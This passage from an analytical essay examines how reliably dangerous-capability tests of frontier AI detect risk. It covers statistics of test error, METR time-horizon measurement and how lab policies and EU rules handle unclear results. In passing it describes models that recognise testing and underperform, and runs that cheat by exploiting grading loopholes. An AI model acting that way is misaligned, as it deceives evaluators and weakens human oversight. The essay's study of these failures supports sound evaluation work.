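Kaur's partial remedy is a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability in question. The developer runs its test on that model several times and counts how often the ability shows up. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Reporting it would be an easy improvement. The rate would measure how reliably testers can bring out a skill, but not whether that skill is enough for a novice to do harm. It would also overstate the test's sensitivity if the new model, unlike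 the reference model, recognized that it was being tested and held back. The false-alarm rate is even harder to estimate because doing so requires models known to be harmless.

Even a measured sensitivity would not apply to every dangerous model. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places danger on a single scale and assumes that tests can detect different levels at different rates. The chance of noticing that a model has passed a threshold is 1 − e^(−*A*), where *A* is the detection rate added up over all levels between the threshold and the model's true position. A test is therefore most likely to miss models that have only just passed the threshold. If the rate is constant and the sensitivity is 0.8 for a model some distance past the threshold, it is 0.55 for a model half as far past and 0.96 for one twice as far.

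Bova and colleagues also assume that a model always fails tests of abilities it lacks, so their tests never raise false alarms. This assumption is hard to accept for a quiz that stands in for laboratory work. They acknowledge that detection rates are typically difficult to estimate in such a young field.

Not knowing a single test's sensitivity has little effect on the test's value. If the sensitivity is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0, the test is worth 5.12 at a prior of 4%, the same as if the sensitivity were known to be 0.8. The uncertainty matters more when a developer runs two tests with the same unknown sensitivity, because if one is poor, so is the other, and they will tend to miss the same models. At a prior of 30%, the pair is worth 1.11, compared with 3.39 if both sensitivities were known to be 0.8. A developer who relies on many clear results should therefore worry about any weakness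 the tests might share.

Without measured error rates, the developer can still work out how good a test would have to be. At a prior of 4%, a flag changes the decision if it is at least 1.26 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, which even a mediocre test should manage. At 0.4%, it must be 13 times as likely. At 30%, a clear result changes the decision only if it is about eight times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. This last requirement looks demanding, because *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. With tests this weak, adding safeguards after a flag is much easier to justify than leaving them out after a clear result.

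### What expert forecasts can provide

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a formal way to collect the judgments behind a prior. Experts look at which benchmark tasks a model of a given ability can do, infer its other abilities, and estimate numbers such as an attacker's chance of success. They give a best guess and a confidence interval, following a four-step procedure meant to reduce overconfidence.

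But nobody can check most of the answers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contrasts hacking with biology. Experts on hacking can compare their estimates with breach reports, lists of known software flaws and trials on simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks have a base rate of effectively zero, so experts have to imagine how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to complete each step. The paper calls the results "structured expert priors rather than empirical posteriors". Better procedures can make such estimates more consistent, but there are no outcomes to test them against.

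*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests language models as the panel of experts. This is much cheaper than convening people, and researchers can check whether the models' estimates respond to evidence, agree with human experts and are accurate on questions with known answers. The problem remains, though, because there is still no direct ground truth for an attacker's chance of success against a defended target.

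Forecasts of the intermediate steps can be checked, and so far they have been poor, with some too low and others too high. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most did not expect an AI model to match a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Forecasts for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues were too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people, whose median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would finish the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40%, while superforecasters, who have a record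 of accurate predictions, forecast 16%.

Together, the two surveys suggest that experts underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated how much the models would help in the laboratory. A developer could easily make both mistakes at once.

Experts also tend to be too sure of their estimates. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite studies in which 20% to 45% of true values fell outside ranges that were supposed to contain 98% of them. Weather forecasters do much better because they make many similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Hammitt and Shlyakhter argue that overconfidence usually makes information look less valuable than it is. In the running example, a developer who estimates 0.4% when the evidence supports 4% will reject a test worth 5.12, but one who estimates 4% when the evidence supports 30% will run a test worth nothing.

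The surveys can instead help estimate the harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. These are probabilities of a catastrophe, so they bear on *L* rather than *p*. The experts also estimated that the risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if protections against jailbreaks and legally required screening of DNA orders were then added. This suggests that the two safeguards together can avert most of the added harm. But only a government can legally require screening, so a developer can't credit the whole reduction to its own safeguards.

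Parry and colleagues also asked people in advance how particular results would change their minds, which is the information needed for a value-of-information calculation. The median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The actual result lowered the median from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who answered the second survey did not change their estimate.

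*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given ability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack. The developer needs only a rough prior, because everyone whose estimate lies between 1.3% and 17.0% should want the test that costs 1. That is a 13-fold range, but in the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If people at a company disagreed that much about whether a model was dangerous, some would conclude that the test was worth running and others that it wasn't, even if they all did the arithmetic correctly.

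## How measurement error affects a result near a threshold

The worked example assumed a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. In practice, the developer compares a test score with a threshold, and an error in the score can put it on the wrong side. Some of this error is random, because a different set of tasks, or another run on the same tasks, would give a slightly different score. Random error averages out as the number of tasks grows, but bias doesn't, because it pushes every score in the same direction. Adding tasks can therefore make a biased test more likely to give the wrong result near the threshold.

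### Random error

Suppose a test has *n* tasks and a model completes a share *p* of such tasks on average. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the measured pass rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This is roughly how far the measured rate typically lies from *p*. For a model with an expected score of 55%, it is 7.0 percentage points on 50 tasks and 3.5 on 200, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

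Say the developer adds safeguards if the score reaches 60%. The 55% model is below this limit, so adding safeguards to it would be a false alarm. On 50 tasks the gap of five points is only 0.71 standard errors, and the model reaches the limit by chance 24% of the time. On 200 tasks the gap is 1.42 standard errors, and the figure falls to 8%. (These figures use the normal curve. Counting whole tasks, with 30 out of 50 treated as reaching the limit, gives 29% and 9%.)

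A model with an expected score of 65% scores below the limit 23% of the time on a 50-task test and 7% of the time on a 200-task test. If dangerous models have an expected score of 65% and harmless ones 55%, the 50-task test has a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.76. With 200 tasks, these rise to 0.93 and 0.92.

A model whose expected score is exactly 60% reaches the limit about half the time, however many tasks there are. Jiang and Yang (2026) prove a similar result for factories in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*. A manufacturer may measure 20 to 50 of a supplier's parts, estimate an index of how comfortably the supplier's parts stay within specification, and approve the supplier if the estimate is at least 1.33. If the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval tends to one half as the sample grows.

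Using more tasks narrows the range of true scores for which the outcome is in doubt. With a 60% limit and 50 tasks, a model whose true score is within about nine points of the limit has more than a 10% chance of scoring on the wrong side of it. With 200 tasks, the range is about four and a half points, and narrowing it to one point would take around 3,900 tasks.

A developer loses almost nothing by misjudging a model that is exactly at the limit, provided the limit is set where the two actions have equal expected loss. Misjudging the 65% model is worse, but extra tasks make that less likely. Repeated attempts are a bigger worry, because a developer who reran the 50-task test with fresh tasks, stopping as soon as a score came in below 60%, would clear the 65% model within three tries 54% of the time.

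### Related tasks and repeated runs

The formula treats every task as independent evidence, which is rarely true. Tasks often come in families, and a model that can do one task in a family can probably do the others. If 200 tasks form 40 families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times what the formula gives. The test then provides as much information as about 91 independent tasks, and the chance that the 55% model triggers a false alarm rises from 8% to 17%.

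METR's best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon, has this problem. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks in 79 families. To get an interval, METR draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizon for each draw. This method is sensible because it lets a whole family drop out at once.

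Repeating a task reduces measurement error less than adding a new task does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each task six times and gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, running 50 such tasks six times each gives an estimate about as precise as running 69 different tasks once. Even unlimited runs of the 50 tasks would only match 75 different tasks run once. This limit applies when the tasks are a sample of some wider kind of work, as they nearly always are. If the developer cared only about those 50 tasks, enough repeated runs would remove nearly all the error.

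The number of tasks near the limit also matters more than the total. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task between two and four hours, and those few failures lowered the fitted curve.

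### Why more tasks can make a biased test worse

Now suppose that a model could complete 65% of the tasks with full elicitation, which is above the 60% limit, but scores 55% on average because the testers give it poor tools. Adding tasks makes the test more likely to clear the model wrongly, because the score varies less around 55%. The test wrongly clears it 76% of the time with 50 tasks, 92% with 200 and 99.9% with 1,000.

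Fixing the elicitation would cut the 76% to 23% without adding any tasks. A gap of ten points is plausible, because the 30% gain from elicitation that Phuong reported would raise 55% to about 72%.

A developer usually won't know whether its elicitation was weak. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of this, the test's sensitivity is 0.66 with 50 tasks and 0.76 with 200, and no number of tasks can raise it above 0.8. Past a few hundred tasks, the developer would do better to spend its money checking the elicitation than adding more tasks.

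### Errors that lower the score

Giving a model too little computing time is a common reason that tests understate its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task, and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes. Stopping every run at 40 minutes would probably have cut off much of Sol's work and made the gap between the two models look larger than it is.

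Tools have a similar effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the other systems connected to it. To handle this, METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where it picks a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the main tasks and afterwards checks whether the limit on how much text the model could use was high enough. These checks are part of why an evaluation that should take about a day to run takes at least one to two weeks.

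Models may also recognize that they are being tested, or underperform on tests for other reasons, which would lower scores in the same way.

### Errors that raise the score

A model may have seen the questions, or their answers, during training. In an analysis published in March, METR (2026) looked for signs of this by recalculating each model's horizon without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' horizons moved by 5% to 10%, some up and some down. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would take it below a threshold of one eight-hour working day.

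That looks like contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from the five tasks in METR's suite that belong to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never done. METR observed that Opus 4.6 is good at this type of task in general, and concluded that the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can move the result. That is plausible, but all five tasks are public, so the comparison can't show whether Opus 4.6 did well because it had seen the tasks or because it is good at that kind of task. Finding out would take new private tasks of the same kind.

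A model may also score too high by cheating, which means exploiting a loophole in the automatic marking instead of doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find runs with possible cheating, and human reviewers then decide which runs to re-score.

The measurement error that is hardest to estimate comes from tasks that are poor proxies for the real harm. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on the group's own work tasks. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI ability.

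Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies, both at 80% success. The extrapolated figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap is surely error in the extrapolation, since Naam converts scores on one index into horizons on another. But if the gap were a tenth as large, the extrapolated figures would still be three or four times the reported ones.

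Developers can't use these findings to correct the result of a hacking or biology test. Ordinary office work is messy in ways that an attack may not be, and an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. The gap between test results and real-world performance may be different again in biology, where participants in the laboratory trial gained much less than one might have expected from written tests.

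### Saturation

When a model completes nearly every task, its score is precise but gives the developer a poor estimate of its ability. On 50 tasks, the standard error is 7 percentage points for a model that scores 50% and 2 points for one that scores 98%. But near the top of the scale, a large gain in ability raises the score only slightly. Statisticians often measure ability by the logarithm of the odds of success, and on that scale the standard error at 98% is about three and a half times as large as at 50%. A score of 100% sets no upper limit on the estimate of ability, because a model that could only just do every task would get the same score as a far more capable one.

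OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Scores this near the maximum can still show that a model has passed a developer's limit within the test's range, but not whether it has reached a limit above that range that calls for stronger safeguards.

Adding harder tasks helps for a while. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR already described the new suite as "nearly saturated".

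### What METR's interval can and cannot settle

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

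A single figure like that can hide a very wide interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had set a limit of eight hours, or one working day, the estimate would be above the limit but the lower end of the interval would be below it. If the limit were one 40-hour week, the estimate would be below it but the upper end would be above. The whole interval falls on one side of the limit only if the limit is under 5.3 hours or over 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the two ends of the interval are about 13 months of progress apart.

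The interval for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, was about as wide. METR (2026) estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An eight-hour limit would fall inside both models' intervals, even though the estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice the estimate for Opus 4.5.

The upper end of 66 hours is also an extrapolation, since no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. METR gets it from a curve. It assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time *t* is

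1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve leaves almost no room for failures on very easy tasks, yet models do occasionally fail them, and each such failure flattens the whole curve. METR tried replacing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the imaginary model was strictly better. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using.

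The interval doesn't account for some other errors. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. In noisy data, the longest task lengths are likely to be overestimates. METR thinks correcting for this could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

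*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds an error in the other direction. METR averages only the times of people who finished a task, and accounting for those who failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for random error in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%. But if the human times were biased, all wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. The true horizon behind an estimate of 12 hours could then be about 5 hours or about 28.

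The trend is much more robust than the level, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But this helps little with a release decision, which depends on whether the particular model is past the limit.

### Comparing three decision rules

A developer can respond to measurement error by changing the score at which it acts. Under the simplest rule, it acts if the point estimate reaches the 60% limit. Under a more cautious rule, it acts if an upper confidence bound reaches 60%. The bound used here is the score plus 1.645 standard errors, which should lie above the model's expected score 95% of the time. The developer can also keep a fixed safety margin by setting an alert threshold at 50%.

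The table gives the share of models that each rule misclassifies. The harmless models have expected scores of 40% and 55%. The dangerous model has a true ability of 65%, but in the last column weak elicitation lowers its expected score to 55%.

| Rule | Tasks | Acts from a score of | False alarms, 40% model | False alarms, 55% model | Misses, full elicitation | Misses, weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
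| Point estimate | 50 | 60% | under 1% | 24% | 23% | 76% |
| Point estimate | 200 | 60% | under 1% | 8% | 7% | 92% |
| Upper bound | 50 | 48.4% | 11% | 83% | 1% | 17% |
| Upper bound | 200 | 54.2% | under 1% | 59% | under 1% | 41% |
| Alert threshold | 50 | 50% | 7% | 76% | 1% | 24% |
| Alert threshold | 200 | 50% | under 1% | 92% | under 1% | 8% |

The upper bound protects against random error, but its margin shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so with weak elicitation, going from 50 tasks to 200 raises its miss rate from 17% to 41%. The alert threshold's margin stays at ten points, and its miss rate falls from 24% to 8%. Extra tasks help only while the model's average score stays above the alert threshold. If weak elicitation lowered the dangerous model's score by 20 points instead of ten, the model would average 45%, which is below the alert threshold, and extra tasks would again make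 a miss more likely.

Both cautious rules catch most harmless models that score just under the limit. To see whether this is worth it, take the running example again, with its costs of 10 and 200 and a prior of 4%. Suppose that all harmless models have a true score of 55%, that there are 200 tasks, and that weak elicitation lowers every model's score by ten points. Releasing without a test has an expected loss of 8. Leaving out the cost of the first test, the rules compare as follows:

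| Rule | Expected loss, full elicitation | Expected loss, weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards at 60% | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Add safeguards if the upper bound reaches 60% | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Add safeguards at 50% | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| At 50%, test again carefully, then add safeguards at 60% | 2.5 | 1.6 |

With full elicitation, adding safeguards at 50% is worse than not testing, because nearly every harmless model gets safeguards it doesn't need. With weak elicitation, the plain 60% rule is nearly useless. The rule in the bottom row does reasonably well in both cases, assuming an alert leads to a second test that costs 1 and uses 200 fresh tasks with full elicitation. A false alarm then usually costs 1 rather than 10, so the developer can tolerate many of them.

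These results depend on harmless models scoring close to the limit. If they scored 40%, adding safeguards at 50% with full elicitation would have an expected loss of 0.4, about the same as with perfect information. The 60% rule would have an expected loss of 0.9. The developer should check how earlier models scored before choosing a margin.

The margin also has to be about as large as the likely bias, which would make it very large for time horizons. If the limit is 40 hours, allowing for ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 puts the alert threshold at about 17 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the developer tests that often, the threshold has to be halved again, to about 9 hours, to allow for improvement between tests. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was already above that, though the estimate from the private tasks alone was not.

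## What company policies and laws require when a result is unclear

When a model scores close to a limit, its developer often can't tell whether the model has crossed it. Company policies, and now some laws, set out what the developer should do then. A policy can require safeguards unless the developer rules out danger, or only once tests have shown danger. This choice largely determines whether another test is worth running.

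If the safeguards stay on until the developer rules out danger, the developer can only relax them after further tests, because an alarming result leaves them in place. An alarming result can change the decision only if the safeguards stay off until tests show danger, in which case the developer would tighten them. A reassuring result would then have no effect.

In the running example, safeguards cost 10 and avert an expected harm of 200 if the model is dangerous, and the test flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones. Suppose that ruling out danger means getting its probability below 1%, and that showing danger means getting it above 50%. Leaving out the cost of the test itself, its value under each rule is:

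| Rule | Prior | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses freely | 4% | 8 | 2.88 | 5.12 |
| Developer chooses freely | 30% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Safeguards unless tests rule out danger | 4% | 10 | 2.88 | 7.12 |
| Safeguards unless tests rule out danger | 30% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Safeguards only once tests show danger | 4% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
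| Safeguards only once tests show danger | 30% | 60 | 15.1 | 44.9 |

When the prior probability of danger is 4%, a developer that must rule out danger gains more from the test than one that can choose freely, because without the test it would have to pay for the safeguards. A developer that waits for proof of danger gains nothing from a single test, since a flag raises the probability to only 25%. It would need flags from two independent tests, which would raise the probability to 73%.

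A test can look valuable only because the developer's rule for acting without it is bad. At a prior of 30%, the test looks extremely valuable to a developer that waits for proof before adding safeguards. But even with the test, that developer's expected loss is 15.1, compared with 10 if it had added the safeguards immediately.

Testing is also more valuable when the default is more drastic. If the developer had to withhold the model until it ruled out danger, at a loss of 60, the same test would be worth 50.7 at a prior of 4%.

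### Three company policies compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle unclear results differently. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. The published text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from September 2025. The table uses biological weapons as the example threshold.

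| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could cause a catastrophe | High: meaningful help for novices in making a known threat. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or making a threat without human help | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
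| Standard of proof | A reasoned case about the risk that remains, with no fixed score | Test results and overall judgement, with scores treated as a lower bound | An alert from early-warning tests, then a fuller assessment |
| Default action | Keep the existing safeguards | High: no release without sufficient safeguards. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | At the alert: a response plan. At the threshold: no release without an accepted safety case |
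| Repeat testing | Risk report every three to six months, and extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | For each new or changed release that might reach a threshold not already covered by safeguards | Often enough that a model should not pass the threshold between rounds |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

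### Anthropic's move from thresholds to overall risk

From October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to make an affirmative case that each model was sufficiently far from the policy's capability thresholds. If the company couldn't, it had to apply the safeguards for the next level. Version 2.2 of the policy (2025) still began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

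It was hard to say how far was far enough. The original policy of 2023 had called for a sixfold margin in effective compute. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It dropped the figure. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of better methods. (It kept the rule of testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute.)

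By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the assessments needed were more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, it released version 3.0 of its policy, which kept capability thresholds but separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, the policy recommends that any developer past the automated-research threshold make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

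Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports that estimate how much risk remains after safeguards, state whether its models have crossed the thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. For example, the argument about misaligned models (those that pursue aims their makers did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how Anthropic trained the models, how it monitors them, and whether it would catch harmful behaviour in time. If a capability test refuted the claim about covert capabilities, Anthropic could still argue from the others that the overall risk was low.

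This gives capability tests less weight and safeguard tests more. As the running example showed, once a model is probably dangerous, the remaining risk depends much more on how well the safeguards work than on another capability score. An overall risk estimate therefore describes what a release decision depends on better than a threshold alone does.

Anthropic has not fixed a level of remaining risk at which it must stop, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a given result would have changed anything. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the automated-research threshold. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have needed more safeguards if it could not rule out that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived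 from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic has since declared this threshold met based on progress it expects. Under the current policy, crossing the threshold leads to more monitoring, security work and outside review, but not automatically to a halt.

For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing safeguards, so another test of whether a model can help novices is unlikely to change which safeguards it uses. A test of whether a model can replace a world-leading weapons specialist could still change them, because Anthropic would extend the safeguards to more kinds of request if a model crossed that higher threshold.

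### OpenAI's lower bound and Google DeepMind's alerts

OpenAI treats the abilities that any one-time attempt brings out in a model as a lower bound on what users may later get from it. Taken literally, this means that a low score alone can't rule out danger, because someone may find better tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but that success on them doesn't establish that it has. Both points are reasonable, but together they leave many results unclear, and in those cases the default action matters more than the score.

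OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no explicit default for unclear results. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can then either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. But for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, the framework requires OpenAI to either overcome the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound on the model's true performance.

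OpenAI reports that it has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. But it gives this as an example of a safety margin and doesn't promise to do it every time. Without a firm rule, someone planning tests at OpenAI has to guess whether the company will be as cautious next time.

At the Critical level, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company slowed work on its Astra model in August because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. By then the company was already rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

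OpenAI has also proposed moving the burden of proof to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Under such a rule, an unclear result could stop training as well as release. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

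Google DeepMind handles uncertainty by setting its alert thresholds low enough that a model should not reach the Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. The original 2024 version of its policy aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. An alert triggers a response plan, which may include testing more often and preparing safeguards sooner. Google did both when Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the hacking alert in 2025, though it judged that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level.

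This resembles the rule of testing again carefully after an alert, which did reasonably well in the worked example with both full and weak elicitation. That rule relies on the second assessment being better than the first. If Google DeepMind repeated the early-warning tests with the same tools, it would probably repeat their errors.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves to consider what other developers have released, without changing what counts as a dangerous ability. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for its higher biological threshold. A rival's release in 2026 therefore doesn't make a new model count as less capable. In the running example, it can change *L*, the harm that safeguards avert, but not *p*, the probability that the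 model is dangerous.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. If it is unsure whether these conditions are met, it must keep its safeguards in place. A less demanding route is available when the Safety Advisory Group first decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the decision.

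Anthropic's clause works the other way round. Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them. Without either kind of evidence, it has made no commitment to delay. That is probably the usual situation, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Information about competitors could then matter more to the decision than another test of its own model.

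If Anthropic goes ahead partly because others pose similar risks, it must publish its analysis of competitors, explain how that affected its decision, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge any significant absolute risk from its own models, even if it thinks they add little to the total risk.

The case for such clauses is that total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints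 than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice.

Critics reply that the commitment was useful because it was inconvenient. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who developed the idea with METR, one original aim was to get companies to work urgently on safeguards by making further progress depend on having them. A company that can justify continuing by pointing to a rival has less reason to hurry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Others dispute that it ever promised to pause alone. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

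A single lax release can also lower the standard for everyone if each company needs only to stay slightly more careful than the least careful one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk guards against this only if OpenAI applies it strictly, and OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met.

The competitor argument is much more persuasive against halting development than against adding safeguards. A company that halted for a long time could lose its place at the frontier, but adding filters on biological questions would put it at relatively little disadvantage. A single company can also pause on its own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. However, Anthropic had released new models earlier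 that month, so this is weak evidence that it would accept a long delay while rivals moved ahead.

Legislation could remove much of the problem by binding competitors as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, and limits on the speed of development. Existing laws are more modest.

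### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. A developer that signs it defines tiers of risk and decides in advance what it will accept. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin, so the default is to hold back. If it can't reach that judgment, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or take other suitable measures, and then assess the risks again.

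The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that users might get round. These are the right concerns, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. If the margin is smaller than the bias from weak elicitation, a developer could believe it had allowed for that bias and still miss most models just past the limit.

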